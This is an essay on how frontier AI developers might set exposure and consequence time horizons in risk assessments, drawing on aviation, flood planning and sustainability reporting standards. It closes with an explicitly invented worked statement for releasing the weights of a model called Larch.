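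Some safety regulators avoid choosing a horizon by limiting risk per unit of exposure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For an aircraft that flies 75,000 hours, the limit is about 0.0075% over its life, and an airline can do the same calculation for its whole fleet. An AI company could likewise state a risk per million conversations, but it would have to add a date, because users with next year's tools may be able to do more harm in the same number of conversations.

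### The steps and their basis

The procedure below combines these rules with the results on flood defence, nuclear waste and AI progress. The reporting standards were not written for AI, so applying them to it is an inference. The table shows which steps have a precedent.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision that the rating will serve | Precedent: the ISSB links horizons to strategic planning |
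| 2. Set the exposure window by how long the system will stay in use | Inference, similar to an engineer's design life |
| 3. Make that window at least as long as the slowest protective measure's lead time | Inference from flood planning |
| 4. Set a consequence window for each harm | Partial precedent: the ISSB requires a horizon for each risk, but not two separate windows |
| 5. State the assumed growth in capability | Precedent: the ISSB requires companies to state assumptions about technology in their scenario analysis |
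| 6. Rate each risk at two or more horizons and show any change in ranking | Precedent in the EU for several horizons; inference for the ranking |
| 7. Give an expiry date and trigger conditions | Precedent in AI companies' own policies |
| 8. Explain the choices | Precedent: the ISSB and EFRAG both require this |

### From the decision to the exposure window

An assessment has to take its horizon from the decision it informs, because AI has no agreed target like the Paris temperature goals. A safety team choosing filters for next month's update needs a risk rating that covers a few months. A board deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs one that covers several years, because it can't reverse publication. A single rating would cover the wrong period for at least one of them.

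For a model that runs on the company's own servers, the exposure window can end on the date the company plans to switch it off. An open-weight model has no such date, so the company can look at how long people kept using its earlier models. It should also allow for attackers, who may keep a copy for much longer than ordinary customers do.

A company might propose a much shorter window if it expects a rival to publish an equally capable open-weight model in, say, four months. It could argue that its own release only gives attackers a four-month head start, and count just those months. This is a fair estimate of what the decision changes. But if every company reasons this way, each assessment counts only a few months of harm, and nobody assesses the years in which all the models are available together. An assessment should therefore state whether it covers the extra risk from one release or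 the total risk from similar models.

Developers can reasonably object that they can't answer for models that other companies haven't built yet. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a report on an expert meeting in Oxford, point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. They want public bodies such as AI safety institutes to supply information about the wider risks, which companies could combine with tests of their own models. Climate reporting has a similar division of labour. A company has to name the scenarios it used and where they came from, but it doesn't have to predict the world's climate policy. If a public body published two or three scenarios for AI progress, every developer could rate its products against the same ones. That body could start with the dates that the EU code of practice asks companies to estimate.

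The exposure window must also cover the lead time of the slowest protective measure that anyone is seriously considering. Adding the interval between assessments, as the trigger formula for sea walls does, is safer. If the measure takes 24 months and the company reassesses every six months, the window would be 30 months.

### When the long-range figures are guesses

The consequence window should depend on the harm. A customer can replace a stolen password in minutes, while a pupil who never learned to write may feel the effects throughout a career. A workable rule is to follow each harm until people have repaired it or it has at least stopped growing. If the assessor can't see that far, the statement should mention that the harm was still growing when the window closed.

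Reporting standards address the objection that such estimates are guesses, and that putting a number on a guess makes it look like knowledge. Under the ISSB's rules, a company can leave out a figure for a financial effect if the uncertainty would make it useless, but it must then explain why and describe the effect in words, including which parts of its accounts the effect is likely to change. According to EFRAG, even a very uncertain estimate can be useful if the company explains its main assumptions.

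Companies may also prefer to give no estimate because a wrong one could embarrass them later. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), which put the revised standards into law, makes clear that a company can update its estimates of future financial effects without having committed a reporting error. AI companies would benefit from the same understanding, since almost any five-year estimate they publish will need correcting within months. But the Commission also gave companies an extra year before they must report these effects, so regulators evidently find them difficult too.

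The ISSB lets a company omit figures for future effects if it lacks the skills or resources to produce them. This exemption is reasonable for a medium-sized manufacturer, but it would be a bad one to copy for companies that train leading AI models, since they can afford to hire forecasters.

Where figures aren't possible, Caputo and colleagues recommend scenarios worked out in advance. The risk is in the highest tier if the full scenario happens and in a lower one if only parts of it appear. For dependence on AI, the full scenario might be that hospitals can't treat patients during a computer failure. A partial sign might be that newly qualified nurses fail a test of dosage calculations when they work without AI. The assessor can look for these signs without giving a probability. However, managers dividing a budget tend to favour risks with numbers over those described in words, as may already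 happen with the British government's chronic risks.

### Growth in ability and growth in use

An assessor should state the assumed growth as a doubling time and give the date of the measurement it is based on, since AI's doubling time has changed a good deal within two years. Even an accurate doubling time covers only part of the problem, because a new ability does no harm or good until somebody uses it.

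In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities, though they expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

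If they are right, an estimate of job losses should start from how long companies take to reorganise their work, not from a doubling time of 129 days. The exposure window for jobs would also need to be longer, since much of the effect would come years after the models that made it possible. Their argument seems weaker for cyberattacks, because criminal groups don't need procurement approval and a computer can check whether an attack has worked. An assessor can accept their view for one risk and not for another, which is a good reason to state growth in capability and growth in use separately.

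Society's resilience has been called the most neglected defence against AI risks. It suits anyone who distrusts long forecasts, because a hospital that can keep working through a computer failure is better off under nearly any forecast. But resilience often takes years to build, so someone still has to look far enough ahead to see that the work is worth starting.

### Two horizons side by side

Every rating should cover at least two periods: a standard one, so that readers can compare companies, and one long enough for the decision. The EU's one-year and five-year boundaries would do for the standard periods. If the risks rank differently from one period to another, the assessor should say so, because few readers will compare the periods on their own.

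Hoes and Gilardi found that concern about distant dangers doesn't displace the public's concern about present harms, but a safety team still has limited time to work on both. Reporting both horizons helps a little, because an urgent risk stays at the top of the one-year list whatever happens in the five-year one. Averaging the two lists into a single score would be a mistake, because the larger five-year numbers would dominate. Managers must still decide how to divide the team's time, whichever horizon the assessment uses.

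A company can pick the period that makes its product look best. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on acceptable risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company can also lower its estimate by shortening the horizon, without falsifying any numbers. Campaigners are tempted to lengthen the horizon, because almost any growing risk looks alarming over twenty years.

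Fixed standard periods remove most of this freedom. The assessor can also choose any additional period before seeing the results, as medical statisticians do when they write a cut-off time into a trial's protocol. For later changes, EFRAG has a useful rule that a company redefining a measure must normally recalculate the previous year's figure using the new definition. Readers can then tell whether a difference between the years is real or comes only from the new definition. Under the same rule, an AI company that moved from a five-year to a two-year horizon would also have to publish its previous rating recalculated over two years.

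Some of the reasons for a horizon, such as the date of the next training run, may be trade secrets. EFRAG allows a company, in exceptional cases, to omit information that would seriously harm its commercial position, but the company has to disclose that it has used the exemption and reconsider it at every reporting date. AI companies already redact parts of their risk assessments, and a similar rule would at least show readers where the gaps are.

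### Whether frequent review is enough

Some developers may prefer to reassess often instead of using long horizons, which is sensible for many risks. A company that reviews its chatbot every month and can change a filter in a week needs to look only about five weeks ahead. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing at defined points from before a model's main training until after its release, which also suits a technology that changes in steps.

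But frequent review doesn't shorten lead times, and it is even less useful after an irreversible decision, because the company may discover a mistake in the next assessment but be unable to correct it.

A rating needs an expiry date as well as trigger conditions, to cover changes that nobody noticed or thought to list. Another European reporting rule requires a company to describe anything important that happens after the end of the reporting year but before managers approve the report. An AI risk report with a coverage date in mid-July and publication in mid-August could also describe anything the company learned in between.

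### A completed statement

Suppose a company plans to publish the weights of a model called Larch on 1 March 2027. The company and all the figures are invented. The statement is about whether to publish the weights or offer the model only through the company's own servers.

The exposure window is five years from publication. The company chose this length because about 90% of the copies of its earlier models were out of use within five years. The window also had to be at least four and a half years, because the slowest protective measure takes four years and the company reassesses every six months. The statement expires on 1 September 2027.

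| | Cyber misuse | Loss of skills | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious level | An attack closes a hospital network for a week | Trainee office workers' failure rate in a test without AI rises by 10 to 30 percentage points | A country loses a tenth of its entry-level office jobs |
| What the company counts | Attacks with Larch or modified copies | Use of all similar models, about a tenth of it Larch | Use of all similar models, about a tenth of it Larch |
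| Slowest protective measure | Replacing old hospital software: 3 years | Changing workplace training: 2 years | Setting up new apprenticeships: 4 years |
| Consequence window | 2 years after an attack | 15 years after training | 10 years after the job loss |
| Slow growth | Hazard rate starts at 6% a year and halves every year | 2.5 points a year | Hazard rate starts at 2% a year and grows by half every year |
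| Fast growth | Hazard rate stays at 6% a year | 5 points a year | Hazard rate starts at 2% a year and doubles every year |

The hazard rate for cyber misuse never rises, because Larch doesn't improve. In the slow case, software makers fix the flaws it can find and attackers move on to newer models. In the fast case, better tools and cheaper computing let attackers do more with Larch, which cancels out the fixes. Nobody knows exactly how much skill loss is serious, so the company treats every threshold between 10 and 30 points as equally likely.

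| Chance of reaching the serious level | Cyber misuse | Loss of skills | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year, either growth rate | 6% | 0 | 2% |
| Within five years, slow growth | 11% | 13% | 23% |
| Within five years, fast growth | 26% | 75% | 46% |

A different risk ranks first in each row: cyber misuse over one year, job loss over five years with slow growth, and loss of skills over five years with fast growth. A statement that gave only one row would mislead readers about how the risks rank, even if all its numbers were right.

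The ranking is meaningful only if the three serious levels are about equally bad, and the company had to use the consequence windows to judge whether they are. If a worker who loses a job earns less for ten years, a one-year window would count only a tenth of the lost pay. Job loss would then look much milder than the hospital attack, which does most of its damage at once.

The company also had to rate loss of skills and job loss for all similar models together, because a threshold can't easily be split between companies. With fast growth, the failure rate rises by 25 points in five years. If ten developers each supply a tenth of the use, each adds 2.5 points. Each could truthfully report that its own model will stay below the lowest serious level, but the trainees would still have lost the skills. A public body's figures would be most useful here, since no single developer can see the total.

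Employers may need to act during the first year, even though the figure for loss of skills that year is zero. With fast growth, the rise reaches 10 points after two years. Changing workplace training also takes two years, so employers would have to start on the day Larch comes out. With slow growth, they have two years to spare. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on weak evidence may lead to unnecessary or useless measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

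Stating the lead time shows how long each measure can wait, though it doesn't resolve the dilemma. Employers could spend a few months testing trainees without AI to find out which growth rate is more accurate. If the faster rate is right, they will be a few months late. That delay may be acceptable if it avoids redesigning every training course for nothing, especially if trainees can relearn the skills afterwards. The same delay is harder to defend for cyber misuse, because the hazard is highest in the first year.

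The numbers that matter most to the board are the ones its decision can change, and these aren't necessarily the largest in the table. If the company keeps Larch on its own servers, people will use other models instead, and the ratings for skills and jobs will barely change. A government should worry about those ratings, but they give the board little reason to choose one option over the other. The decision can have more effect on cyber misuse. Suppose the company delayed publication by six months and used the time to help hospitals' software suppliers fix the flaws that Larch can find, and that this halved the hazard rate from then on. The five-year risk after publication would fall from 11% to 6% with slow growth, and from 26% to 14% with fast growth. The board can weigh that reduction against six months of lost goodwill from people waiting for the weights.

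If the company publishes, it will redo the rating before September if any of these things happen:

- somebody publishes a modified copy of Larch that passes a hacking test the original failed
- the cost of running Larch falls by half
- the trainees' failure rate rises by more than two points in six months
- Larch's share of use doubles
- advertised entry-level office jobs fall by 3% in a quarter.

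Hospitals, employers and governments could act on a new rating, but the company could do much less. It could warn hospitals, help them detect attacks and withhold the next model's weights, but it couldn't withdraw Larch. If it offered Larch only through its own servers, it could respond to the same trigger by switching the model off the same day.
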